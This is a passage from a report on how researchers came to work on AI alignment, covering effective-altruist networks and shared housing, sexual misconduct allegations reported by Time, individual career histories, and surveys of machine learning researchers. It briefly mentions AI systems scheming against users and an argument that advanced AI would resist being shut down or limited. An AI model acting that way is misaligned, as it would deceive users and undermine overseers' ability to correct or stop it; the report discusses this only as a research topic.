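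The disclosure is strong evidence that people already in the field had close ties. The funder's director shared a house with two of the grantee's researchers, who also advised the funder. The pattern continued after 2017. Christiano went on to found the Alignment Research Center, later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, as Transformer reports.

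The disclosure is not evidence that anyone was recruited through the house. By the time it was made, Karnofsky was directing grants on AI risk, and Amodei and Christiano were working at OpenAI and advising him. It would count as recruitment only if one of them had moved in with other plans and taken up AI safety because of the others. Open Philanthropy did not say when they began living together or how any of them became interested in AI safety. They may have shared a house because they already worked on the same problem.

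### When home and work overlap

In February 2023 Time published an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Seven women connected with EA described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault, much of it in the Bay Area. Many spoke anonymously because so few people and organisations controlled the jobs they wanted. One said that a man whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs had arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She said she learned on arrival that she was expected to stay in his home, and that he then made a sexual remark to her.

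Another case involved the San Francisco house with the founders and AI researchers. In late 2021 a woman accused her former boyfriend, who helped run the house, of sexual misconduct. The woman who ran it with him also said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, and she recommended that he step down. Both women said the other residents then turned on the co-leader. He denied both allegations and said the co-leader was using them to keep control of the house.

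The residents discussed what to do in a shared document. One suggested that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and worked out a chance of between 27% and 96% that "you are living with someone who has done something horrible". If a fraction *q* of people have done such a thing and *n* other people live in the house, the chance that at least one of them has is

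1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

The resident's figures fit an *n* of about 31, but they give the chance for any 31 people picked at random. They don't account for two women having complained about one particular man, which was the evidence the residents were supposed to be weighing.

A mediator from the community recommended that both leaders step down, although nobody had accused the female co-leader of sexual misconduct. The man's former girlfriend got the impression that the mediator was urging her not to go to the police, and remembered that his important career was a focus of the conversations. The mediator told Time that others had misrepresented her words, that she believed the women, and that she often advises against involving the police because it can be traumatic and unhelpful. Only the man resigned. Both women said they had gone to the police.

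Julia Wise, who handled such complaints at CEA, told Time that she had received about 20 a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She questioned whether EA was to blame, since sexual misconduct happens everywhere and some of the accused were barely connected to the movement. CEA has no list of who belongs to EA, so nobody can calculate a rate of complaints to compare with the rate elsewhere. When Wise restricts someone's participation, she prefers to do it privately to limit the harm to them if the accusation is wrong.

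Wise is right that the rate is unknown, but this doesn't answer the women's complaint about dependence. Someone who reports a colleague in an ordinary job may lose the job but still have a home, friends and other possible employers, while in these circles she may risk all of them at once. One woman who accused a man of sexual coercion told Time that friends began to cut her off soon afterwards, in messages so alike that they seemed to follow a template.

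Cheap housing can make the dependence worse. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* examines the few rationalist groups that have become harmful to their members, and finds that most of those members were in precarious positions, some barely able to pay for a place to sleep in the Bay Area. Someone who relies on a cheap room to leave a software job and study alignment may not be able to afford to move out.

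In late 2022, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan wrote on the EA Forum that the community's culture was hostile to women. She took the post down after many responses, one of which called it "bigoted" towards people with several partners. Future Perfect's *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), written by a member of the community, called the stories in Time "horrifying and infuriating" and asked what had to change. In Blackpool, a friend of CEEALAR's director acknowledged the risk of combining a home with a workplace, but knew of no serious incident there and said the living and working areas were so separate they could be in different buildings.

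The field also loses recruits because of such harms. Sonia Joseph began reading EA blogs at 12 and later went to the movement's gatherings near Boston. In 2018, when she was 22 and starting out in AI research, she met a prominent man in the field who was nearly twice her age. She told Time that over dinner he defended sexual relationships between very young women and older men as a way to pass on knowledge, and that she felt he was grooming her. She has since moved away from EA, partly because of how it treats women.

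## How individual researchers came to alignment

Interviews, CVs and grant reports cover most of the path that eight researchers took from first contact to work on alignment. A survey can count how many people name a book or a student group, but it doesn't show what it led to. Some of the eight said what they might otherwise have done. A question mark in the last column means the answer is a guess based on what the researcher was doing at the time.

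| Researcher | Type | Ties that mattered | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Early recruit | A book, then peers, a funder and a mentor | Research on the mind or AI? |
| Neel Nanda | Early recruit | A student group, an adviser, then a mentor | Finance |
| Ethan Perez | Early recruit, on 80,000 Hours' account | Reading and advisers | A robotics start-up |
| Daniel Ziegler | Early recruit | EA, and a housemate | Another job in computing? |
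| Dan Hendrycks | Early recruit | A personal suggestion, and reading | Quantitative trading |
| Alex Turner | Switcher | Reading | His original doctoral topic? |
| Catherine Olsson | Neither (from neuroscience) | Friends, and an acquaintance at OpenAI | Data science |
| Josiah Lopez-Wild | Neither (from logic and philosophy) | A fellow doctoral student | Philosophy of science? |

### Recruited before they specialised

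Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against the people using them. According to the testimonials in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, in 2015, and he later took a master's degree and a doctorate to prepare for work on safety. He looks like a machine learning researcher who changed direction if you read only his website, which lists a master's degree in machine learning, a doctorate at Tübingen in Germany on making Bayesian machine learning faster, and then, from May 2023, Apollo.

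That last detail comes from a summary that Bergal had an AI model write and then lightly edited. In his own words, Hobbhahn gives most of the early credit to people he looked up to, who were already considering AI safety and nudged him towards it. In *Meet our Alumnus*, an interview for the Tübingen AI Center at his old university, he instead remembers the talks and seminars of those years and how easy it was to meet top professors. The accounts can both be true, but the alumni interview alone gives no reason to call him an early recruit.

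In July 2022 Marius Hobbhahn received $30,103 to do safety research for nine months alongside his doctorate. He already knew the subject. The funder's record of the award, *Marius Hobbhahn*, mentions his good track record of posts on the Alignment Forum, and he had started part-time at the research group Epoch a month earlier. He says the money removed his excuses. He had worried about whether safety work was financially responsible and whether it would cost him a stable career, and it encouraged him that somebody was willing to bet on him.

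The funder lists Apollo's founding among the grant's outcomes. Hobbhahn says Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, where he had time to develop a research agenda and found his first colleagues. He also credits his MATS mentor, Evan Hubinger, and others in the Bay Area who urged him to try, and the donors who provided the starting capital. Each may have been necessary, so several organisations could count Apollo among their successes.

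Neel Nanda took longer to decide. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Yudkowsky, and through it found LessWrong and EA. He went to a rationality summer camp at 17 or 18 and later made friends in the EA group at Cambridge. Even so, he was fairly sure he would go into finance, and AI safety seemed weird and vague to him.

In his second year he had a call with 80,000 Hours. He concluded that he had been too much of a perfectionist, and that he could try the work without committing to it for life. The adviser also introduced him to people in the field, some of whom he already knew but hadn't thought of approaching. He graduated in 2020, when the pandemic had made a master's degree unappealing, and nearly accepted a full-time job at Jane Street, a trading firm. Instead he spent a year on three safety internships, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute,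 at DeepMind, and at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. He considers the first "kind of useless" in terms of impact and the last a bit of a mess, but by the end of the year he could see that there were real jobs in the field. Anthropic then hired him, and he found that mechanistic interpretability suited him while working there with Chris Olah as his mentor.

Nanda could well have gone into finance, so the networks deserve more credit for his career than for most researchers' careers. But the pandemic also played a part, as did an internship at DeepMind that made the work feel like a career. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he later came to run a team at DeepMind more or less by accident, because its leader stepped down a few months after he joined.

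#### Two versions of Ethan Perez's career

According to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*, Perez found the organisation's list of pressing problems while he was an undergraduate in computer science. He then read *Superintelligence*, became convinced that AI safety was worth investigating, and talked it over in advising calls. He was particularly inspired by debate, a proposed technique in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges who wins. While interning at Mila, he considered leaving to start a robotics company with a friend from his lab, which would have meant postponing a doctorate. After a last-minute call with an adviser, he chose the doctorate. He wrote his thesis at New York University on correcting undesirable behaviour in language models, and joined Anthropic in 2022.

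While finishing his doctorate, Perez gave an interviewer a somewhat different order of events. He said he had been looking for a useful way to apply his mathematics and programming, and 80,000 Hours suggested machine learning research as a possibility. He enjoyed his first project and went on to a doctorate, during which he became more involved in safety, especially after reading a paper on debate.

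The two versions agree on the main facts, and a short profile has to simplify, but the order of events affects whether Perez counts as a switcher. If concern about AI came first, he trained in machine learning in order to work on safety. If it grew during his doctorate, he was already a machine learning researcher when he turned to safety. He would then be a switcher whom the networks had recruited first into machine learning, with help from 80,000 Hours, and later into safety.

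Perez has also explained his motives with an argument rather than a story. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Ethan Perez*, he argues that the harm an AI system does often depends on the gap between its training objective and the one people care about. Such an argument could persuade someone who had never spoken to an adviser.

The effect of the last call is also unclear. The robotics company might have failed within a year, leaving Perez free to apply for the same doctorate, or it might have taken up his whole career.

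#### Daniel Ziegler's two weeks at Stanford

Ziegler and Catherine Olsson described their careers in *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Ziegler said he came to AI safety through effective altruism. He had studied computer science at MIT and helped to prove mathematically that a file system would never lose data, but had hardly any experience with machine learning. Towards the end of his degree, he became convinced that AI might soon have a huge effect on the world and applied for doctorates in machine learning to do safety research.

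Stanford accepted him, but he went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of machine learning to catch up on and no research idea that he thought would make a big difference. An online analysis of his DNA had also wrongly indicated that he had a rare heart condition. After some time off, he spent about six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. He and a housemate went through a list of about fifty papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and picked a few to reproduce in code. OpenAI and MIRI both offered him jobs, and he joined OpenAI's safety team.

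Ziegler enrolled in a machine learning doctorate because of AI safety, which makes him an early recruit. His CV could suggest that he switched to safety later, since he started the doctorate before taking his first safety job. He had already chosen the field when a housemate helped him enter it.

80,000 Hours introduced the episode by comparing the six weeks with the six years that a doctorate might have taken, and reported Ziegler's view that many others could do the same. The comparison makes the short route look slightly better than it was, because Ziegler had already been programming for years and said he would have hoped to do useful safety research during the doctorate too.

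#### Dan Hendrycks and the EA label

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. At school he read Shelly Kagan's philosophy book *The Limits of Morality*, which made him want to work exceptionally hard. In Hendrycks's first year at university, Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, suggested that he go into AI, and he chose it over quantitative trading. He has also cited *Superintelligence* as an influence. In 2016, while still an undergraduate, he was the main author of a paper on a component of neural networks that was not specifically about safety, so his publications alone would not show that he was recruited early.

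Hendrycks denies being an effective altruist. A critic in the online discussion *Dan Hendrycks and EA* doubted this, pointing out that he had done an 80,000 Hours programme, worried about human extinction, and taken $13 million from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation. Someone replied that they had also taken EA money and attended EA conferences without being an effective altruist, and that Hendrycks was most likely telling the truth. Hendrycks has written that he has found the Bay Area's EA community intellectually unsatisfying since he began his doctorate at Berkeley, but that for a long time nobody else was working seriously on AI risk.

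Both sides could be right, because a movement can draw someone into a field without that person joining the movement. Hendrycks was already in the field before the $13 million, so the money doesn't explain how he entered it. His first-year conversation with Stern is much better evidence of that. A survey of alignment researchers' early influences might pick up his case, which a survey of people who identify with EA would miss.

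Dan Hendrycks found at least one later position without the networks' help. According to TIME's article *Dan Hendrycks*, he emailed a senior employee of Elon Musk's company xAI to ask how it would approach safety, and this led to his becoming its safety adviser. He thinks his graduate research helped him get it.

### Researchers who already had a field

Alex Turner is the clearest case among the eight of someone switching to alignment. He had read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at university in 2016, but *Superintelligence* persuaded him a year later that AI safety was a big problem. By then he was doing a doctorate in AI on another subject. He taught himself a lot of mathematics from a MIRI reading guide, made a point of getting to know safety researchers, and won an internship at CHAI in 2018. He then changed his research topic and his supervisor. He didn't have to be trained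 from scratch, but the switch still took about a year of study on his own and a university that would let him start again with a new supervisor.

Catherine Olsson took a job at an AI company before she had made up her mind about the risks. After studying computer science and brain science at MIT, she began a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University. She was unhappy there for a long time without knowing why. She now thinks the work was too solitary and slow, and that she lacked a goal beyond curiosity. She left after three years with a master's degree, expecting to do data science at a company she didn't care about.

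Olsson knew Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, slightly from MIT. She asked him whether he had any jobs, and he was hiring software engineers. She had friends who worried about the long-term effects of AI, and she wanted to see what it was like to be somewhere people discussed them. She acknowledged that she was also attracted by the prestige and high pay of deep learning, which was on the rise. She noticed only after she arrived how few people were thinking very seriously about the long term, and she began to steer her career with that in mind. When the podcast came out, she was at Google Brain, studying how tiny changes to an image can make an AI system mislabel it.

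She would have left neuroscience anyway, but her friends' concerns made OpenAI more attractive. She might have joined Brockman's company even if it had made accounting software. It is also hard to say which of her jobs was her first in safety. She worked as a software engineer at OpenAI, and her research at Google would have made sense to someone who had never heard of existential risk. She told the podcast that AI safety is not one field, and that people who use the phrase may be doing completely different kinds of work.

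Josiah Lopez-Wild was a doctoral student in logic and philosophy of science at the University of California, Irvine, when he began talking to Daniel Herrmann, a more senior student in the department. Herrmann worked on alignment and often talked about it, mainly because it interested him. Lopez-Wild says that without those conversations he would not have taken the subject seriously. He found the problems absorbing and realised he might have the right skills for them.

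Moral arguments had little to do with Lopez-Wild's interest in alignment at first, partly because Herrmann didn't make any. By contrast, advisers at 80,000 Hours ask people to think about what the world needs before they think about their own skills. Lopez-Wild still thinks recruiters should talk about the importance of the work, show that it is interesting and solvable, and avoid far-fetched scenarios. His case suggests that researchers who already have their own field may respond to a good problem sooner than to a warning about extinction. Such cases are easy to overlook because recruitment programmes don't record conversations in philosophy departments.

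### Eleven interviews

The podcast with Olsson and Ziegler inspired someone to interview eleven AI safety researchers, including Turner, Hendrycks and Perez, and turn their experience into advice for newcomers. The interviewer looked for people in a variety of organisations, roles and subfields, but warned that the sample was not random and left out people who had tried and failed to enter the field.

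All eleven were at least familiar with EA or the rationalist community, and most were actively involved in one or both. Three said *Superintelligence* was particularly important in their decision to work on safety, and three said the same of 80,000 Hours' writing. Many had taken part in early-career programmes at places such as MIRI, CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

Familiarity is a low bar. Someone who has worked on alignment for a few years has almost certainly heard of LessWrong, whatever first brought them to the subject. Eleven is also a small number. If a fraction *u* of all alignment researchers knew neither community, the chance that eleven picked at random would all know at least one is

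(1 − *u*)^11.

If 24% of researchers in the field had no familiarity with either movement, a random sample of eleven would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. So even a random sample of that size could not have ruled out a share that high, and this sample was not random.

The short biographies of the eleven are more informative than the headline finding. Five of the eleven seem to have been early recruits. Stephen Casper is the clearest case. He was interested in EA at school and moved from biology to statistics and machine learning because of *Superintelligence*. The others are Hendrycks, Perez (by one account), Scott Emmons and Justin Shovelain. Shovelain was reading about AI risk by about 2003 and chose his university courses to help reduce it.

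Two of the researchers, Turner and Ondrej Bajgar, were already in AI when they turned to safety. Bajgar was working on language at IBM and grew worried at the big AI conferences that the field was moving fast while few people considered the long-term effects. But an argument about the future of AI had first drawn him into machine learning. When he was a mathematics student, a popular blog post convinced him that AI would be enormously important.

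The remaining four are harder to classify. Ramana Kumar had read LessWrong since 2008 and was doing a doctorate on computer-checked proofs when he went to a MIRI workshop. He began collaborating with people he met there, received a grant, and joined DeepMind when it was building its safety team. John Wentworth spent five years as a data scientist while studying the nature of agency on his own, and in 2018 he discovered that MIRI had published very similar work. William Saunders read EA and rationalist writing as a student but first learned machine learning during a master's degree and at Google. Vael Gates came from neuroscience and prefers not to be called an AI safety researcher.

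A different set of interviewees could have had quite different careers. Three of the eleven had dropped out of doctorates, and almost all the rest had finished one or were working on one. An Anthropic employee responded that they had surveyed the company's technical staff and found nobody with a doctorate in machine learning, although the company had since hired two people who had one.

### Who chooses the stories

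Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, had assumed that superintelligence was a danger for a later generation. At Harvard he joined an AI safety reading group, where he made most of his close friends. At a retreat run by the group, he talked in a hot tub with Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood. He then applied to MATS, did his project at Redwood, and stayed there.

Gabriel Wu, who went from the same Harvard group to OpenAI, describes a smaller push from older students, who noticed him and kept telling him to apply for things. He thinks this made a real difference, because he might not have ended up in alignment otherwise. It took the students almost no effort, and people running a programme could easily do the same.

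These stories don't show how often recruitment works, because they leave out students who attended the same reading group and then went into consulting. The funder's surveys leave them out too. Bergal admits to having cherry-picked the nine people in the article to some extent, and deliberately chose people who had started within the last five years and whose work already seemed valuable. Their stories therefore aren't evidence that a typical member of a student group goes on to work in alignment.

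Organisations also need such stories to survive. At the start of the episode with Ziegler and Olsson, the host, Robert Wiblin, asked listeners to report any way in which 80,000 Hours had changed their plans. He explained that donors needed to know about changed careers to keep funding the work, and that the organisation wouldn't exist without those stories. There's no reason to think that the people who replied made anything up, but someone who had an advising call and carried on as before had less reason to write in.

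A newspaper has less of a stake than a funder in whether recruiting works, though it still prefers a striking subject. The Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) follows Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student who cared about animal welfare and wanted to end animal farming. When he first heard that AI could wipe out humanity, he found it hard to believe. After joining the university's EA club, he came to see alignment research as extremely important. As in the funder's testimonials, hearing the idea was not enough, and the change came after he joined a group.

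People also differ greatly in how much difference they think a programme made. Hobbhahn is certain that his organisation needed MATS. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guesses that having friends at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously sped her up by about six months, though it also led to a summer fellowship that mattered. Organisations that want to impress donors will prefer to quote people like Hobbhahn.

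Even direct studies of switchers can be unreliable. One writer searched the online chat group of an AI safety course for people who had a background in machine learning before they became interested in safety, and asked what had convinced them. Only three respondents fitted this description. They had first heard of AI safety through sources such as 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, and the writer reported that all three named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence. A reader who recalled being contacted later said they hadn't mentioned the book.

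## Machine learning researchers outside the networks

Almost everyone in the surveys and career histories above had already entered the field or was close to entering it, so their answers can't show how a machine learning researcher with no ties to EA or LessWrong responds to the case for alignment, or whether hearing it changes what that person works on.

### Vael Gates's interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates found 92 of the researchers through papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. The largest group was doctoral students, with 38 people, and about two-thirds of the sample worked in universities.

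The invitation offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety, so it shouldn't have attracted mainly people who already cared about the subject. However, Gates recalled that fewer than 5% of the conference authors agreed to take part, and suspected that those who did were unusually sociable or wanted the money.

Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The alignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The shutdown argument is that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them, because either would hinder their goals.

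| Result | Share | People with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of AI safety | 76% | 96 |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 41% | 96 |
| Called the alignment argument valid | 58% | 95 |
| Called the shutdown argument valid | 60% | 91 |
| Might be interested in alignment research | 24% | 55 |
| Said months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs | 51% | 82 |
| Said months later that it had led them to do something new at work | 15% | 82 |

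The figures for the two arguments are on the high side because they include anyone who called the argument valid at any point in the conversation. At least 18 people called the alignment argument valid at one point and invalid at another. People who rejected the alignment argument often said that normal development would solve the problem, or that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release.

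Thirty people who had never heard of AI alignment, slightly over half of that group, accepted the alignment argument. Machine learning researchers can evidently find the argument plausible without years on LessWrong or in a student group.

Researchers who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to turn down alignment research as those who didn't. Among the 50 people with usable answers to both questions, 68% of those who accepted the argument said no, compared with 69% of those who didn't accept it. Gates tended not to ask sceptics about working on alignment, so the comparison leaves out many of them. But the reasons people gave suggest that disagreement was not the main obstacle. Nearly all of the 13 who were potentially interested said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Others said the problem wasn't theirs to solve,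 or that they would want to see examples of it in existing systems first.

#### What predicted a sympathetic response

Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, looked for traits that recruiters could use to decide whom to approach. Researchers were rarely concerned unless they expected AGI to arrive eventually, and nobody who thought it would never arrive was interested in alignment research. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people), and those who accepted both also tended to have more highly cited work. This counts against the idea that the arguments appeal mainly to people too inexperienced to judge them.

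Researchers in reinforcement learning and statistical inference were more sympathetic, and those in computer vision less so, though Gates calls the subfield results chaotic. The analysis tested many relationships without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of these patterns are probably due to chance.

#### Five months later

Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months after the interviews, and 82 replied. Twelve said the interview had led them to take some new action at work, but none of the 13 who had expressed interest in alignment research at the time were among them. The numbers are small, but recruiters who judge a conversation by how keen the other person sounds at the end may be following up with the wrong people.

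Participants could answer the follow-up only with yes or no, so a new action could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a project. Gates did not report anyone moving into alignment. Many participants said the hour-long conversation had changed their beliefs, but most did not change their work.

### Approaching conference authors directly

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered one-to-one calls to experienced machine learning professionals. It was the field's most direct attempt to recruit switchers. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held calls with 311 people. It found 179 of them by emailing researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, another large conference.

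Staff judged that 46% of the professionals they reached by email had no prior knowledge of AI safety, and that another 25% had heard only vague arguments. Staff introduced the risks to them, then discussed technical problems close to each person's own research. They often stressed that safety was a serious field in which people could publish at top conferences and get funding. The other participants, who came through MATS, 80,000 Hours and similar routes, usually knew more and wanted advice on specific next steps.

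Arkose reports that 52% of participants gave feedback on their call, and 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If the call did nothing for those who gave no feedback, the share of all participants is about 41%. Arkose considered speeding up a professor's involvement by one to three months a great outcome, but this is a much smaller effect than a career change. When Arkose closed, a reader asked whether it had tracked participants' later jobs or publications. It seems to have published no such figures.

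Arkose closed because it ran out of money. It had asked for at least $200,000 to run for another year and hold 300 to 800 more calls. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away at least $150 million in 2025. Several funders said the project narrowly missed their standard. Most gave little or no explanation, and Arkose's staff guessed that funders feared a clumsy approach would put senior researchers off. The funders may have been right about Arkose, but the largest programmes they kept funding mostly reach students and people who come forward themselves. That may be part of the reason so few machine learning researchers who switched to alignment appear in the networks' records.

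*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports that machine learning researchers tended to prefer a talk by Gates and introductions to AI safety by Jacob Steinhardt and Sam Bowman, who do machine learning research themselves. They tended to dislike essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy.

### Larger surveys

The bigger surveys of the profession seem to have found different levels of worry about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys from 2022 and 2023, the second with 2,778 respondents. In 2023, 70% thought society should give AI safety research more priority, compared with 49% in 2016. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, and 38% put it at 10% or more.

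In summer 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Of the 4,260 respondents, about 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all more common answers. Only 9% of respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

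O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the earlier survey for asking respondents to put a probability on extinction, which they say hides how uncertain and varied researchers' concerns are. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. The first criticism has some force, since a person who had never thought about extinction may write down 5% because the form requires a number. However, an open question about a single worry can understate concern about extinction. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction in forty years and that election deepfakes are almost certain next year could reasonably name the deepfakes.

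Many researchers think the danger is real but few think about it most, so the two results are compatible. Grace and colleagues found the same gap within their own survey. They described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's concern that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Of the respondents, 54% rated this problem very important or among the most important in AI, and 57% thought it harder than other problems. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

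O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample from a list of about 165,000 people who had written AI papers since 2020. If the respondents were typical, about 3% of the people on that list, or roughly 5,600, worry about existential risk above everything else. That is several times the thousand or so people who worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2025. But only about 5% of the people contacted completed the survey, and they may not have been typical.

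#### Knowledge of the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and even if all of them agreed, so did about 75% of the other respondents. Yet 43% of the sample thought that people generally overstate such risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

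A third of Field's respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The same was true of 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned respondents knew these terms least well. Field takes this as a reason to teach the basic concepts, but it could also be that people who already find AI frightening read more about it. Gates's interviews are more informative on this point, because Gates explained the arguments to everyone, and people who already knew of alignment were only somewhat more likely to accept them.

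Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found more concern in interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Ten of the 25 were recruited through other participants' recommendations or contacts from MATS, so it can't be assumed that all were outsiders. But at least ten of the other fifteen were among the 20 who held this view. Some of those fifteen had written about AI systems that improve themselves, which may be why they accepted an invitation that most people declined. Field and colleagues also found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

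### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, were well-known scientists before LessWrong or EA existed. No student group could have steered them into machine learning, so this report can only class them as switchers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely about the risks of AI, and that he puts the chance of human extinction from loss of control at 50%. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in 2023 Bengio saw a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic".

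The networks' ideas may have influenced Hinton and Bengio, even though neither needed a career adviser. People around MIRI and Oxford had been publishing arguments about uncontrollable AI for two decades, so a scientist who came to share the worry in 2023 had plenty of their work to read. The networks also gave concerned scientists ways to be heard. Hinton and Bengio both signed the 2023 statement, published by Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

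Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, described his worry about AI systems' objectives in 2014 and founded CHAI at Berkeley two years later. CHAI then took in people who had become interested in alignment through the networks, including Nanda and Turner. An established professor could give them academic supervision, which they couldn't get on LessWrong.

By 2026, prominent scientists and people from policy groups were writing together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has Hinton, Bengio and the reinforcement learning pioneer Andrew Barto among its co-authors, along with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and several AI policy organisations. Prominent scientists don't all agree about the risk, however. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe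 at effectively zero, according to Field.

### Recruiting without the EA label

Student organisers have found that they attract more people when they advertise AI safety alone. A founder of MIT's alignment group reported in 2023 that its programmes had received about five times as many applications as the university's EA programmes, with similar amounts of outreach. The ratio was higher among applicants with relevant skills. About two dozen students who had excelled in international competitions or had substantial research experience took part in the alignment programmes, compared with very few in the EA ones. The founder thought the pattern was similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge.

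Graduate students and professors also responded better to AI safety groups. The organiser said this was because these groups spend more time on technical questions, where an expert can contribute. A doctoral student in machine learning might go to a talk on interpretability but skip one on how to compare charities.

The timing of the comparison favoured AI safety over EA. ChatGPT had just made AI a subject of general interest, and the collapse of FTX had damaged EA's reputation, although the organiser thought few top students held this against EA. Applications are also a poor guide to later careers. The organiser acknowledged that many of the people likely to do the most good had joined EA first and switched to AI later, and might not have joined an AI safety group.

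Groups that drop the EA label remain connected to the networks. The MIT organiser had previously run Stanford's EA group, and expected some students to become sympathetic to EA because effective altruists ran much of the programme and wrote much of the reading. A student who joined such a group might truthfully answer in a survey that EA had nothing to do with their career choice. Survey questions that name EA will therefore tend to understate its role in recruitment as more groups drop the label.

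Technical workshops are another way to reach researchers who have no interest in a movement. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, held one with the Center for AI Safety in 2026 on how to verify AI systems from training to deployment. A computer scientist could attend out of interest in the problem, which is also why Lopez-Wild first took up alignment. Gates later led content for FAR.AI's events and helped develop specialised workshops, according to the profile *Vael Gates*.

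Some people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. A critic on the EA Forum accepted that a movement's name can put allies off, but worried that organisations would forget why they had wanted those allies. The critic had more than once met someone who had finished BlueDot Impact's course and seemed unaware that anyone was concerned about human extinction. If that is common, some new recruits are joining the field for different reasons from the people who recruited them. That may not matter if they do good alignment research, but it would be a mistake to assume they had accepted the original argument about extinction.

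### More applicants than places

Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer. Student interest has also grown in university departments. Academics had long kept their distance from the alignment community, so students who wanted to work on alignment had few professors to choose from. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that academia has no shortage of students. Their demand for supervisors has drawn some researchers who study language processing into mechanistic interpretability.

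Concern has also spread inside the AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Some of the companies' safety staff, such as Nanda and Perez, came through the networks, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many came from engineers who became worried by watching the systems improve.

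The networks are less necessary than they were for telling people that the problem exists. Persuading one more student to apply is also less valuable, because MATS now has roughly 18 applicants for each place. That competition lowers *p* in the multiplier argument for an ordinary recruit, though an exceptional one could still be worth a great deal of effort.

But the rise in applications doesn't show that people can now enter the field without the networks. MATS and many of the other programmes that newcomers apply to depend on funders with close ties to EA, so more people are seeking the networks' training and money, even if fewer first hear of alignment from them. The rise also doesn't show that more established researchers are switching to alignment. Most MATS scholars in the winter of 2023–24 had no doctorate, and nobody has published a count of applicants who already had a career in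 machine learning.

Gates recommends offering those researchers concrete projects close to their current work, because few are willing to abandon a whole line of research. A university colleague could suggest such a project as well as anyone in EA, if the colleague knew enough about alignment to see where the researcher's skills would fit.

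## Whether the networks make the field insular

People who call alignment research insular are usually making four claims: that recruits resemble one another, that employers hire people they already know, that a few funders decide what researchers study, and that outsiders don't review the research. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a team could hire only friends and still submit every paper to outside review. Some figures exist on how alike recruits are and on outside review. The source of much of the money is clear, but how far funders influence research is not, and the evidence on hiring is little more than examples.

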